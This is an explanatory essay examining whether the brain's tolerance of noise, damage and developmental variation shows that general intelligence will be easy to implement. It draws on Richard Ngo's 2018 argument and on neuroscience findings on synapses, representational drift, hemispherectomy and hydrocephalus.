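# Can the difficulty of building general intelligence be inferred from biological evidence?

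## The argument from the brain's error tolerance

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across most of the domains that people can handle, including new ones. Human brains have it, so people often use biology to estimate how hard it will be to build in a machine, asking how much computation a brain performs, how much information the genome holds, or how long evolution took to produce humans. Another line of evidence is the brain's error tolerance, the degree to which it keeps working when its parts, structure or surroundings change. Neurons, the cells that carry the brain's signals, are noisy. Injuries kill some of them, and no two brains grow in the same way, yet most people learn to talk, plan and hold a job. Some writers infer that intelligence is not delicate, and that engineers will find it fairly easy to build once they know roughly how it works.

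Richard Ngo made this argument in his 2018 essay *How hard is implementing intelligence?* Ngo is a computer scientist who, as he told 80,000 Hours, later did research at DeepMind and then joined OpenAI's governance team. He describes the brain as very messy. Neurons depend on nutrients and hormones carried in the blood, and they signal by releasing chemicals that drift across a gap. The skull shakes constantly and sometimes takes a hard knock. After brain damage, or in people with birth defects of the brain, whole regions can reorganise and take over lost functions.

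Ngo calls the brain's error tolerance pretty strong evidence that intelligence "isn't necessarily fiddly to implement", and suggests that once researchers know roughly which algorithms lie behind human intelligence, tuning them until they work will be fairly easy. The second claim needs further support, because the brain shows only that at least one form of intelligence tolerates errors, not that the versions engineers try to build will too.

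Ngo wrote the essay after disagreeing with a friend named Alex, a mathematician, about how surprising it would be if nobody had built such a machine in 200 years. Alex was used to seeing brilliant people struggle with problems that are simple to state, such as Fermat's last theorem, where one small error can invalidate a proof. If intelligence is like that, a nearly correct design won't work at all. Ngo had learned the opposite lesson in a different field. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can have extra tapes or make non-deterministic choices and still compute the same things. In machine learning, where programs improve by learning from data, a new method can beat the previous best by any small margin, so experimenters can reach a good design gradually.

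The contrast is old. *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic in computer science* reproduces a passage in which John von Neumann blamed the difficulty of formal logic on its "rigid, all-or-none concepts". Ngo thought both hunches were biased, because mathematicians solved their easy problems long ago and have only hard ones left, while computer scientists have barely started on their messy ones. Evidence from the brain is attractive partly because it does not depend on which of the two fields a person comes from.

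### Neurons, networks and settings

The details of the argument depend on how brains and their artificial counterparts work. When the voltage across a neuron's outer membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a long fibre to the cell's far ends. At the junction with the next neuron, called a synapse, the spike can release neurotransmitters, chemicals that cross a narrow gap and bind to the next neuron's receptors. This either pushes that neuron towards firing (excitation) or holds it back (inhibition). The size of the effect, the synaptic weight, changes with past activity in both neurons. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives round figures of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. Ngo places abstract thought in the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex,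 which is the brain's folded outer layer.

An artificial neural network is a much simplified imitation of this in software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes such networks as large numbers of units, which stand for neurons, together with weights, which stand for the strength of synapses. The weights make up most of a network's parameters, the numbers it learns. To train the network, a program runs it on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

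People, not training, decide how many layers of units the network has and how large each nudge should be. Engineers call these settings hyperparameters, and a bad choice can make the network learn slowly or not at all.

The brain can be similarly divided into learning machinery and learned content. The machinery is the learning rules, wiring plan and settings that the brain has before experience. The content is the connection strengths and skills that this machinery acquires from experience. People who build artificial networks have to get the machinery right, but they don't write the learned content by hand.

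### Three kinds of difficulty

The difficulty of building general intelligence has several parts, which a bicycle can illustrate. Discovery difficulty is how hard it is to find the algorithm that produces general intelligence. For the bicycle, this was the difficulty of finding out that a rider can balance on two wheels in a line by steering into each fall, which is far from obvious. Implementation difficulty is how hard it is to get a working system once the algorithm is roughly known. For the bicycle, this means choosing the wheel size, fork angle and frame length, and the difficulty is modest because many combinations ride well. Resource difficulty is the amount of computation, data and money that a working system needs. A bicycle similarly requires tubing, rubber and bearings, however well its builder understands balance.

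The tolerance argument concerns only the difficulty of implementation, which Ngo treated separately from the difficulty of discovery. He was fairly pessimistic about discovery. He thought that significant conceptual advances had to come first, that clarifying concepts such as abstraction is hard, and that making them rigorous enough to turn into code is harder still. His median guess for transformative AI was more than sixty years away. In a companion post, *Deep learning* (2018), he expected the next breakthroughs to come from some variety of neural network but thought several objections to the methods of the time were a long way from being overcome. One came from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who placed deep learning at the level of finding correlations, below the level of predicting the effects of an intervention.

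Ngo reasoned that brains set an upper bound on the computation intelligence requires, and that supercomputers already exceeded it. Yet most of the famous successes in AI had needed the best hardware of their day. He reconciled the two by suggesting that an efficient design could probably run on existing machines, but is much harder to find than one that works at all. Carlsmith later estimated the bound, judging it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ basic arithmetic operations per second are enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, "which may be very hard to create". A supercomputer of 2020 could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷. Running a system also takes far less computation than training it. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. These comparisons don't show how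 exact the design has to be.

The chance of guessing a working design depends heavily on how exact its settings must be. Suppose a design has 20 settings and works only if every one falls within an acceptable range. If each range covers a fraction *p* of the plausible values, a designer who guesses all the settings independently succeeds with probability *p*²⁰. That is about one in eight when *p* is 0.9 and about one in a million when *p* is 0.5.

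If performance improves visibly whenever one setting comes right, the designer can fix the settings one at a time, which takes about 40 attempts on average even in the harder case. Ngo therefore has two reasons to expect easy tuning, neither of which applies to Alex's proofs. The brain's tolerance suggests that the acceptable ranges are wide, and the small gradations of machine learning suggest that designers will see improvement before every setting is right.

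### Copying a brain and designing one

The same evidence had already appeared in a debate about whole brain emulation, the proposal to scan a particular brain in detail and run a faithful software model of it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, suggested that this would not require understanding how the whole system produces intelligence. A database of the brain's low-level details and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment might be enough. Emulation would avoid most of the discovery difficulty but not the other two difficulties.

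The writer Timothy Lee thought that simulating a brain would fail in practice. Lee argued that digital computers have a specification listing which details matter but brains do not, so a modeller has to guess what to leave out, and small errors in each simulated neuron will snowball as they do in weather forecasts. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that a brain, unlike the weather, has the function of turning inputs into suitable outputs, and that any system with this function has to shield its signals from most of the other physical processes inside it. Hanson noted that people function nearly as well after a blow to the head, and that on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters they can still do most of what most jobs require. He also cited about 200,000 people with artificial ears, which reproduce what the natural organ does with signals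 and ignore nearly everything else about it.

Lee objected that biologists knew a great deal about proteins but still could not compute in general how they fold, so good knowledge of neurons might not make simulating a brain tractable either. Hanson answered that proteins, like the weather, did not evolve to process signals. Lee's example is weaker now because AI systems predict the folded shapes of most proteins well, though they do so by learning from known structures and not by simulating the physics.

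Even if Hanson is right, his conclusion is weaker than the one Ngo needs. Someone who copies a brain starts with settings that already work and has to avoid spoiling them, and a careful copier makes only small errors. Someone who designs a learning system from a rough idea of the algorithm has to find workable settings, and may start far from any.

### The four premises

Ngo states the evidence and the conclusion and leaves most of the steps between them unstated. For the brain's tolerance to change a forecast of when AI reaches human level, four things have to be true:

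1. Brains tolerate noise, damage and developmental variation.
2. The tolerance belongs to the learning machinery an engineer must build, and not only to learned content.
3. Tolerance of biological disturbance implies tolerance of a designer's mistakes.
4. Tuning is a large enough share of the remaining work to affect the date.

Other writers have reached premise 1 through different arguments. *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* (2014) observes that people mutate and vary, yet evolution still grows a working brain most of the time, and concludes that intelligence must be "more robust than fine details". *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) emphasizes graceful degradation, which means that performance tends to decline gradually as parts fail. For instance, several pathways carry movement commands from the cortex to the spinal cord, so when an injury cuts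 one, the others can partly compensate.

Premise 2 is needed because a brain could tolerate damage to what it has learned without tolerating changes to how it learns. If an adult loses a few thousand neurons and notices nothing, this shows that the person's memories and skills do not depend on individual cells. But it is little evidence about whether a brain with a different learning rule or wiring plan would have acquired those memories and skills at all. Recovery through relearning is better evidence, since the surviving learning machinery must work in altered conditions, but most of that machinery is still intact. The strongest evidence comes from brains whose learning machinery was different from the start.

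Premise 3 could fail because a machine can tolerate wear and still be ruined by a design error. A bicycle is again an example. It still rides with a buckled wheel and a few missing spokes, but if someone assembles it so that turning the handlebars left sends the front wheel right, hardly anyone can ride it, even though every part is in perfect condition. Biology gives some reason to expect the same of brains. According to *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, natural selection favoured redundancy and variation among neurons because animals live in a hazardous world, and a brain of identical, highly optimised parts would be brittle. If so, the brain's tolerance had to evolve, and it evolved in response to the hazards that animals actually met, which did not include an engineer's conceptual mistakes.

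AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* similarly argues that the likeness of all human brains implies very little about how hard it is to design the step from an AI at the level of a dull person to one at the level of a genius. Some people expect AI to make that step almost at once because human brains are so alike.

Premise 4 concerns how much of the remaining work is tuning. Suppose a forecaster expects twenty more years of work. Learning that tuning will take no time would cut the forecast to eighteen years if tuning had been expected to take two of the twenty, but to five years if it had been expected to take fifteen. Ngo's view in 2018 was closer to the first case, since he thought large conceptual problems remained, and he did not claim that the brain's error tolerance made general intelligence imminent.

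### A reader's objection

A commenter on Ngo's essay was not convinced that a robust brain implies few hyperparameters to adjust. The commenter wrote that it is hard to say which of the brain's settings are crucial to its development and continued functioning, and named three candidates. The first is the balance between excitation and inhibition. Too much excitation can make activity run out of control, as in an epileptic seizure. The second is the correct functioning of a huge class of neurotransmitters and their receptors. The third is the timing of critical periods, the windows in early life when a circuit needs the right experience to develop normally.

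The objection is to premise 2. All three candidates are part of the learning machinery, and a brain might survive a blow to the head because the blow does not damage them. The reader also said that the largest artificial networks of the time had far fewer parameters than the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses, and that existing hardware discouraged researchers from testing highly parallel and sparse algorithms, but these points are about resources and discovery.

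The reader listed factors that may be crucial to learning, but gave no figures for how far the balance of excitation and inhibition, or the level of a transmitter, can drift before learning fails. A factor can be crucial without needing an exact value. A car engine seizes without oil, for example, but any level between the two marks on the dipstick will do. Hanson's point about drugs also counts somewhat against the reader, because many drugs shift these same chemical systems and leave people able to work. But he had adults in mind, whose brains had finished most of their growth and had decades of learned content to draw on. A dose of alcohol that an adult sleeps off may do lasting harm to a fetus, and the developing brain is more like a system that an engineer has yet to train.

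## Noise: how brains compute with unreliable parts

Noise is random disturbance that isn't part of a signal. It enters the nervous system at every stage, from odour molecules reaching the nose at random moments to muscle fibres twitching a little differently each time. Brains must tolerate some noise, since no brain is free of it, but it is less obvious why they can. Perhaps the way a brain computes doesn't depend much on exact values, which would make an engineer's task easier. Or perhaps other parts of the brain keep correcting the values, in which case the engineer may have to build the correction too.

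### Channels and synapses

A neuron's membrane is full of ion channels, protein pores that let charged atoms in and out. Each channel opens and closes at random, and the neuron's voltage depends on how many are open. In a large cell these fluctuations average out. The squid's giant axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's spikes, can be a millimetre across and is almost noiseless. But most of the local axons that link neurons in the cortex are about 3,000 times thinner, and in axons thinner than that, a single channel opening by chance can set off a spike without any incoming signal.

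These rogue spikes become exponentially more frequent as a fibre narrows, until a fibre about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide is useless for communication. The thinnest axons in nature are about that wide, so noise seems to have limited how tightly evolution could pack the brain's wiring. The effects are mild in slightly thicker fibres. In simulations, spikes arrive up to about a millisecond early or late, but fewer than 3% fail to arrive.

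Synapses are much less reliable. When a spike reaches a small synapse in the brain, the synapse releases at most one packet of neurotransmitter, and often none. The effect of a packet depends on how many molecules it holds (around 2,000), where in the gap they come out and how many receptors happen to respond. At many synapses, the response to identical spikes has a standard deviation of more than a fifth of its average, and the known sources of noise can account for all of this variation. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019) compared synaptic noise with channel noise in a detailed simulation of cortical tissue. Even in the cell types with noisy channels, adding channel noise to synaptic noise made repeated runs diverge only marginally faster.

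### One extra spike

The spikes of a cortical neuron also vary when an experimenter repeats the same sound or touch. This variation may not be noise, because the animal's attention may have shifted, or the neuron may be using an efficient code, which looks random to anyone who doesn't know the code.

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, avoided this problem by measuring the effect of adding one spike. They recorded from the part of a living rat's cortex that processes whisker touch. One extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to.

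When a channel opens by chance and causes a spike, the 28 spikes that follow affect further neurons, and within a few steps the exact pattern of firing is different from what it would have been. This happens all the time. London and colleagues calculated that the amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, while a neuron at rest has to rise by about 15 millivolts to fire. This noise would soon scramble a message that depended on one neuron firing exactly two milliseconds after another. It would do little harm to a rate code, in which the message is the number of spikes a group of neurons fires in, say, a tenth of a second, because a few more or fewer spikes among hundreds make little difference.

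Neurons could still compute with exact spike timing if they fired in volleys large and sudden enough to overwhelm the noise. London and colleagues looked for such events and found very few, so they concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code. This supports premise 1, because a computation that depends on firing rates can lose or gain almost any single spike with little effect on the result.

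The amount of noise varies, though. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from the corresponding region in mice while tracking each whisker's movements. More than 70% of the spikes came in milliseconds-long windows after a whisker touched something. The number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is mathematically possible, given that spikes come in whole numbers. Some of what looks like noise in other experiments may therefore be the effect of behaviour that nobody measured. This result is probably compatible with that of London and colleagues, since a touch delivers a strong, sudden input to many neurons at once, the kind of event they made an exception for.

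### How exact a synapse is

A brain stores what it has learned in the strengths of its synapses, so their precision matters more than that of any one spike. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimated this precision from a natural experiment. Occasionally one axon makes two synapses on the same branch of the same neuron. Both synapses have had the same history of activity, so they should be equally strong if learning sets strengths exactly. Any difference between them measures the imprecision.

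The researchers used electron microscope images of the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, to measure the small bulb on the receiving side of each synapse. The bulb's volume is closely related to the synapse's strength. In 17 pairs of synapses where one axon contacted the same branch twice, the standard deviation within a typical pair was only 8.3% of the average volume. When one axon contacted two different branches, the figure was 39%.

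The volumes covered a sixtyfold range. Bartol and colleagues counted two sizes as distinguishable if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time, which requires the larger to be about 17% bigger than the smaller. About 26 such steps fit into the range (1.17²⁶ is roughly 60), and a choice among 26 sizes is 4.7 bits of information.

A synapse that usually fails can't reach this precision from a handful of spikes. If it releases transmitter with probability *p*, it has to average over about (1 − *p*)/(*p* × 0.083²) spikes to reduce the random variation to 8.3%. For *p* = 0.1, that is about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second. For *p* = 0.5, it is 145 spikes, or just under two and a half minutes. These are minimum times because the calculation includes only one source of noise.

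Samavat, Bartol and colleagues later analysed the same piece of hippocampus with a method that sorts synapses into non-overlapping size classes (*Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, 2024). They found 24 classes and a storage capacity of between 4.1 and 4.59 bits, close to the earlier estimate. But this result is based on only ten pairs of synapses, and the standard error on the number of classes is more than five.

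Estimates from other tissue are lower. Samavat and colleagues reported in *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation (Learning)* (2022) that synapses in a different layer of the hippocampus occupied 10 sizes, or 3 bits, even after a laboratory procedure that strengthens them. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022) found a still coarser pattern in the visual cortex of a mouse. Paired synapses there tended to be both large or both small, but their sizes were otherwise unrelated, and the finer differences may be mostly random fluctuation.

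All of these synapses are imprecise compared with computers, which commonly store a number in 32 bits. Learned content evidently does not need finely graded synaptic strengths. The close match between paired synapses in the hippocampus also shows that something in the synapse filters out transmission noise over minutes. Bartol and colleagues suggest it is an enzyme that accumulates calcium signals on about that timescale.

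### Codes that drift

Some disturbances happen over weeks, as synapses appear and disappear. In some parts of the brain, only a small fraction last for several weeks. One might expect the loss of synapses to erase skills.

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, followed the same neurons for a month in mice that had already mastered a task. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze and had to turn right if the walls at the start were black and left if they were white. On any one day, about 29% of the active neurons in the parietal cortex fired in a way that revealed which kind of trial it was. Only about 2% of these neurons did so on every day that the researchers could identify them, yet the mice kept performing well. The mice still needed this region to do the task. When the researchers silenced it in a separate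 group, even weeks after training, performance fell from about 85% correct to just above chance. Neuroscientists use the term representational drift for a change in what neurons respond to without a matching change in behaviour.

A drifting code can remain readable if the changes in different neurons cancel out. If a downstream neuron adds up the activity of two others, one can fall while the other rises by the same amount, and the total stays the same. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020) discusses this idea more generally: drift is harmless if it happens in combinations that don't affect the readout. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) tracked more than 110,000 neurons from six mice for 47 days and found a related kind of order. The similarity between the activity patterns of two sessions decayed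 over about a month, but the change resembled a rotation, so patterns for places close together in the maze stayed close together. Four regions of the cortex also tended to drift faster or slower at the same times, which is hard to explain if every synapse changes at random.

A rotation preserves the relations between patterns, but a readout fitted to the old patterns will still make errors. In the parietal cortex, Driscoll and colleagues could use a fixed readout for over a week. Micou and O'Leary (2026) point out in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* that if independent changes keep accumulating, such a readout must eventually do no better than chance.

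One mathematical decoder updates itself from the neurons' activity alone. It worked best when a few neurons changed abruptly, because small changes in every neuron are easy to mistake for noise. The mouse data did contain sudden jumps. The decoder could track gradual drift only if the drift was slower or the population of neurons was larger and more redundant. Nobody has shown that brains contain a decoder of this kind, though they probably need something that does the same job.

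One candidate is Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. *Representational drift reflects ongoing balancing of stochastic changes by Hebbian learning* (Eppler, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied the auditory cortex of mice that repeatedly heard familiar sounds. When two neurons responded to the same sounds, their other fluctuations later became more correlated too, as expected if firing together had strengthened the connections between them. In the paper's models, neither random change nor Hebbian learning alone could reproduce the data. When the models included both, each familiar sound partly repaired the damage from random change.

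If Eppler and colleagues are right, learned content survives drift only because intact learning machinery keeps repairing the damage, so drift is poor evidence for premise 2.

The cause of drift is still disputed. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) shows in a model that changes in how easily neurons fire could produce drift without any change in the synapses. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) attributes part of it to changes in how animals take in a stimulus. Peters and colleagues still found drift after allowing for changes in the mice's position, speed, acceleration and the forces they applied, but these measurements don't show what a mouse is looking at.

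### Voting and averaging

Engineers have known since the 1950s how to get reliable results from unreliable parts. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), John von Neumann proposed running several copies of a unit and taking a majority vote. If three units each give the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently, then all three are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time.

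This assumes that the part that counts the votes never errs, in which case voting helps as long as each unit is right more than half the time. Von Neumann also considered counters that are themselves faulty. If the units err with probability *η* and the counter reverses the result with probability *ε*, the error after the vote is

*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³).

If three units and the counter that takes their majority vote each err 10% of the time, the result is wrong 12.2% of the time, slightly more often than a single unit. Voting is still worthwhile in a long computation, where errors would otherwise build up from step to step. With 10% counters, repeated voting holds the error at about 15%, however long the computation. But if the counters err more than one time in six, each vote adds more error than it removes, and the output gradually becomes no better than chance.

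Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, applied similar arithmetic to the loss of parts in *Robustness and Recovery*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986). Suppose a machine has ten copies of the part responsible for each function, and an accident destroys half of all its parts at random. A given function is lost only if all ten copies are destroyed. The probability of that is about 1 in 2¹⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Using several copies of one part for the same job is called redundancy. Minsky thought that brains also spread each function over many places and learn several different ways to reach the same goal. Having different ways to reach a goal is a form of degeneracy, in which structurally different parts produce the same function.

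Neurons can average as well as vote. If a neuron adds up 100 inputs that carry the same signal with independent noise, the signal grows a hundredfold but the noise only tenfold. The ear uses copies in this way, with one sensory cell passing its signal to 10 to 30 nerve cells through a specialised, very reliable type of synapse.

All of these schemes depend on the errors being independent. If noise affects all 100 inputs in the same way, adding them up doesn't make the result more reliable, and noise in the cortex is often partly shared. A design mistake is the extreme case. If von Neumann's three units follow the same wrong blueprint, they will all make the same error, and the vote won't correct it.

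### Where brains are less forgiving

Hearing also shows how precise neurons can be. A sound from the left reaches the left ear up to about 700 microseconds before the right, and people can detect differences of around 10 microseconds, roughly a hundredth of the duration of a spike. The brain does this with unusually fast and reliable synapses and by pooling many neurons. This precision is an exception to the picture of the brain as imprecise, but it is a weak objection to Ngo's argument, because people who are deaf in one ear lose most of this ability and are no less intelligent for it.

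The balance between excitation and inhibition matters more. If each extra spike caused 28 more and nothing suppressed them, one stray spike would become nearly 22,000 in three steps. Inhibition prevents this because the extra spikes also excite inhibitory neurons, which suppress other neurons. Drugs that block inhibition can cause a seizure even when every neuron is healthy, so the reader who objected to Ngo's essay was right to call this balance potentially crucial.

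The balance between excitation and inhibition need not be exact. Hanson's point about moderate doses of drugs applies here, since alcohol and many sedatives strengthen inhibition. The brain also adjusts the balance continually. A neuron that has been too active for some time can weaken its excitatory synapses or change the number of its ion channels, and one that has been too quiet can do the reverse. Individual spikes and synapses can therefore be quite imprecise while average activity stays within limits.

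Some of the brain's tolerance thus comes from extra machinery, and an engineer could leave part of it out. Digital chips make so few errors that a program running on them doesn't need thousands of spikes to set one connection. But any large network of units that excite one another can run out of control, whatever its parts are made of. A regulator makes the initial settings easier to choose, because it can correct a bad choice, but designing the regulator can also be difficult. In one model circuit, adjusting inhibition to match excitation kept learning stable as long as the neurons had smooth firing rates. With neurons that fired random spikes, the same kind of adjustment failed and the connection strengths drifted.

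## Damage: what survives when brain tissue is lost

Injuries and operations that remove whole parts of the brain provide the most striking evidence for premise 1. Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, was among the first to measure how much of its brain an animal can lose. In experiments described in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), he destroyed varying amounts of cortex in dozens of rats and counted their errors as they learned to run mazes. Rats that lost more cortex made more errors, especially in the harder mazes, but which part they lost seemed to matter little. Lashley concluded that maze learning depends on how much cortex still works, not on any particular piece of it.

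Walter Hunter, another psychologist, had a simpler explanation. A rat finds its way by sight, touch and smell, and a large lesion is likely to damage more of these senses than a small one. Lashley answered that rats without a visual cortex did worse in a maze than rats that were merely blind, so they must have lost more than their sight.

Lashley also taught rats to choose the brighter of two passages and then removed the back of the cortex, which handles vision. The rats lost the habit but relearned it in about as many trials as they had needed the first time, so the operation had destroyed what they had learned but not their ability to learn it again. Rats that had the operation before any training learned as fast as intact rats, probably because visual structures below the cortex can learn this task.

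### Life with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a child's cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, to stop epileptic seizures that drugs can't control. They call the operation a hemispherectomy. Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004), in *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children*, followed up most of the patients who had it at Johns Hopkins Hospital between 1968 and 1997. The average age at surgery was 7.2 years, and the follow-up tests came 5.4 years later on average. For 53 of the patients, the researchers also had IQ scores (or equivalent scores for very young children) from before the operation:

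| Cause of the seizures | Patients | Mean age at surgery | Mean IQ before | Mean IQ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's encephalitis, an inflammation that gradually destroys one hemisphere | 31 | 9.7 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| Cortical dysplasia, a malformation that arises before birth | 15 | 6.7 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Strokes and malformed blood vessels | 7 | 6.8 | 72.7 | 78.7 |

IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 patients, fell by 15 or more in 11, and rose by 15 or more in eight.

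The operation seems to have done these patients little harm, but the hemisphere they lost was already failing. They had suffered seizures for between three and six years on average, depending on the cause, and the healthier hemisphere may have taken over most functions by then. The comparison therefore doesn't show the effect of losing a healthy hemisphere. The children with Rasmussen's encephalitis, whose seizures began at about age six on average, ended up 24 points below the population average of 100. Disease, seizures and surgery all contributed to that gap.

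Outcomes also vary widely after surgeons disconnect one hemisphere. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* (2023) reports that six of its patients (26%) had severe cognitive impairment, most of it present before the operation, while two had driving licences and had completed university studies.

*Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes six adults who had lost a hemisphere between the ages of three months and 11 years, and who were chosen because they had done unusually well. Their verbal comprehension scores ranged from 91 to 118 and averaged 105.5, slightly above the norm of 100. Their scores for perceptual organisation, which covers tasks such as copying a pattern with blocks, ranged from 72 to 95 and averaged 85. Two of the six had lost the left hemisphere, which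 handles most language in nearly all adults, and still scored 101 and 109 on the verbal scale.

The researchers scanned these six people at rest to find out which areas of the cortex rose and fell in activity together. A standard map, which groups such areas in healthy brains into seven networks, also fitted the patients' remaining hemispheres, and the links within each network were about as strong as usual. The links between networks were stronger than usual, and in four of the six patients they exceeded those of 95% of a comparison group of 1,482 people. Kliemann and colleagues suggest that the extra communication may help one hemisphere do the work of two, but six patients are too few to test this.

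Careful testing can reveal deficits that aren't apparent in a patient's daily life. In *With Childhood Hemispherectomy, One Hemisphere Can Support—But is Suboptimal for—Word and Face Recognition*, Granovetter, Robert and colleagues (2022) tested 40 people who had lost a hemisphere in childhood (median age 16.7 when tested). The participants saw two words that differed by at most one letter, or two faces, for a fraction of a second and judged whether they were the same. Their average accuracy was above 80%, whichever hemisphere they had lost, but significantly below that of matched controls.

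Neuroscience News' *Word and Face Recognition Can Be Adequately Supported With Half a Brain* reports a difference of less than 10%. That is larger than it sounds, because guessing gives 50%. A fall from 90% to 82%, for example, removes a fifth of the margin above chance. Granovetter and colleagues suggest that words and faces compete for space when one hemisphere has to process both.

### Language after a stroke at birth

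Children who lose a hemisphere at seven have already learned to talk, but a baby who has a stroke around birth has to learn language with the brain that is left. In *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022) compared 15 people aged 9 to 26 who had a medium or large stroke around birth with 12 of their healthy siblings. The strokes had damaged some or all of the left-hemisphere areas that normally process sentences.

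The two groups did equally well on three of four language tests, including one with passive sentences and one with clauses nested inside others. On the fourth, a very easy comprehension test, the stroke group scored 98% and the siblings 99.7%. Brain scans showed that all the siblings processed sentences mainly in the left hemisphere, while 14 of the 15 stroke patients did so mainly in the right. The exception was one of the two people with the smallest lesions.

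These results are probably better than average for such strokes, because the researchers chose people with few other medical problems and no complex or recent history of seizures. Even this group processed information somewhat more slowly and had slightly weaker short-term memory. Makin and Krakauer (2023) point out in *Against cortical reorganisation* that most babies who have strokes around birth develop lifelong disabilities, and that only some have normal language. But the successful cases show that a right hemisphere can learn a complete grammar when the left is badly damaged from the start.

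People born with only one hemisphere provide similar evidence. *Hemihydranencephaly*, named after this rare condition, reports that most known patients could keep learning across many cognitive domains. Here too, the surviving hemisphere acquired the skills itself rather than retaining them from a time when the brain was whole.

### Whether brain regions have fixed places

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, drew a broader conclusion from hemispherectomy, that brain regions can't have fixed locations. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he wondered how evolution made people care about something as abstract as their standing in society. Each brain region sits in roughly the same place in everyone, so he considered whether the genome could attach a desire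 to activity at certain coordinates. He rejected this idea because people who lose half the brain in childhood still have all their regions, which "somehow move to just one hemisphere".

The patient data support only part of this claim. Most regions didn't have to move, because a healthy brain has a version of them on each side, so a map drawn from healthy people fitted the remaining hemispheres of Kliemann and colleagues' patients. Language did change sides after the strokes that Newport and colleagues studied, but it moved to the mirror image of its usual position, even in people who still had healthy tissue on the left that might have supported part of it.

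Coordinates that give a distance from the midline, but not left or right, would fit all of these patients. Sutskever's example therefore rules out a theory in which each region has one possible place, but not one in which it has two. The patients also don't keep everything. They usually have a weak hand and lose sight in half of the visual field.

If any patch of cortex could take over any job, the cortex would probably run one general-purpose learning algorithm, and an engineer would have little specialised structure to get right. A takeover by the mirror-image area in the other hemisphere is weaker evidence for such an algorithm, because the two areas have much the same internal structure and connections. Makin and Krakauer argue that no part of the cortex can take on an arbitrary new function, even in early development.

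### Hydrocephalus

Some of the most famous cases involve hydrocephalus, in which fluid builds up in the brain's inner chambers, called ventricles, and presses the surrounding tissue outwards. Roger Lewin's news article *Is Your Brain Really Necessary?* (1980) described the patients of John Lorber, a British paediatrician. In some, the ventricles filled about 95% of the skull. Many of these people had severe disabilities, but half had IQs above 100. One was a mathematics student with an honours degree and an IQ of 126 who, according to Lorber, had virtually no brain.

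Popular accounts disagree about how much brain this student had. The Irish Times' *Remarkable story of maths genius who had almost no brain* describes a layer of tissue less than 1 millimetre deep, where 4.5 centimetres would be normal. Mental Floss' *The Man Without a Brain* describes a brain up to 75% smaller than usual. If the inside of the skull is roughly a sphere that holds 1.4 litres, a 1-millimetre layer lining it would have a volume of about 60 cubic centimetres, or 4% of the total. A layer containing a quarter of the total would be about 6 millimetres thick. A 1-centimetre layer, which might still look alarmingly thin on a scan, would contain more than a third. Choosing between these possibilities requires measurements, and Lorber apparently never published a full account of the student's scans.

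The French case is better documented. *Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier, 2007) describes a 44-year-old man who came to hospital with a weak left leg. When he was six months old, doctors had treated his hydrocephalus with a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. At 14, his leg had become weak and his movements unsteady, but he recovered after doctors revised the shunt. Scans now showed hugely swollen ventricles. He was a civil servant, married with two children, and had an IQ of 75, with 84 on the verbal part and 70 on the rest.

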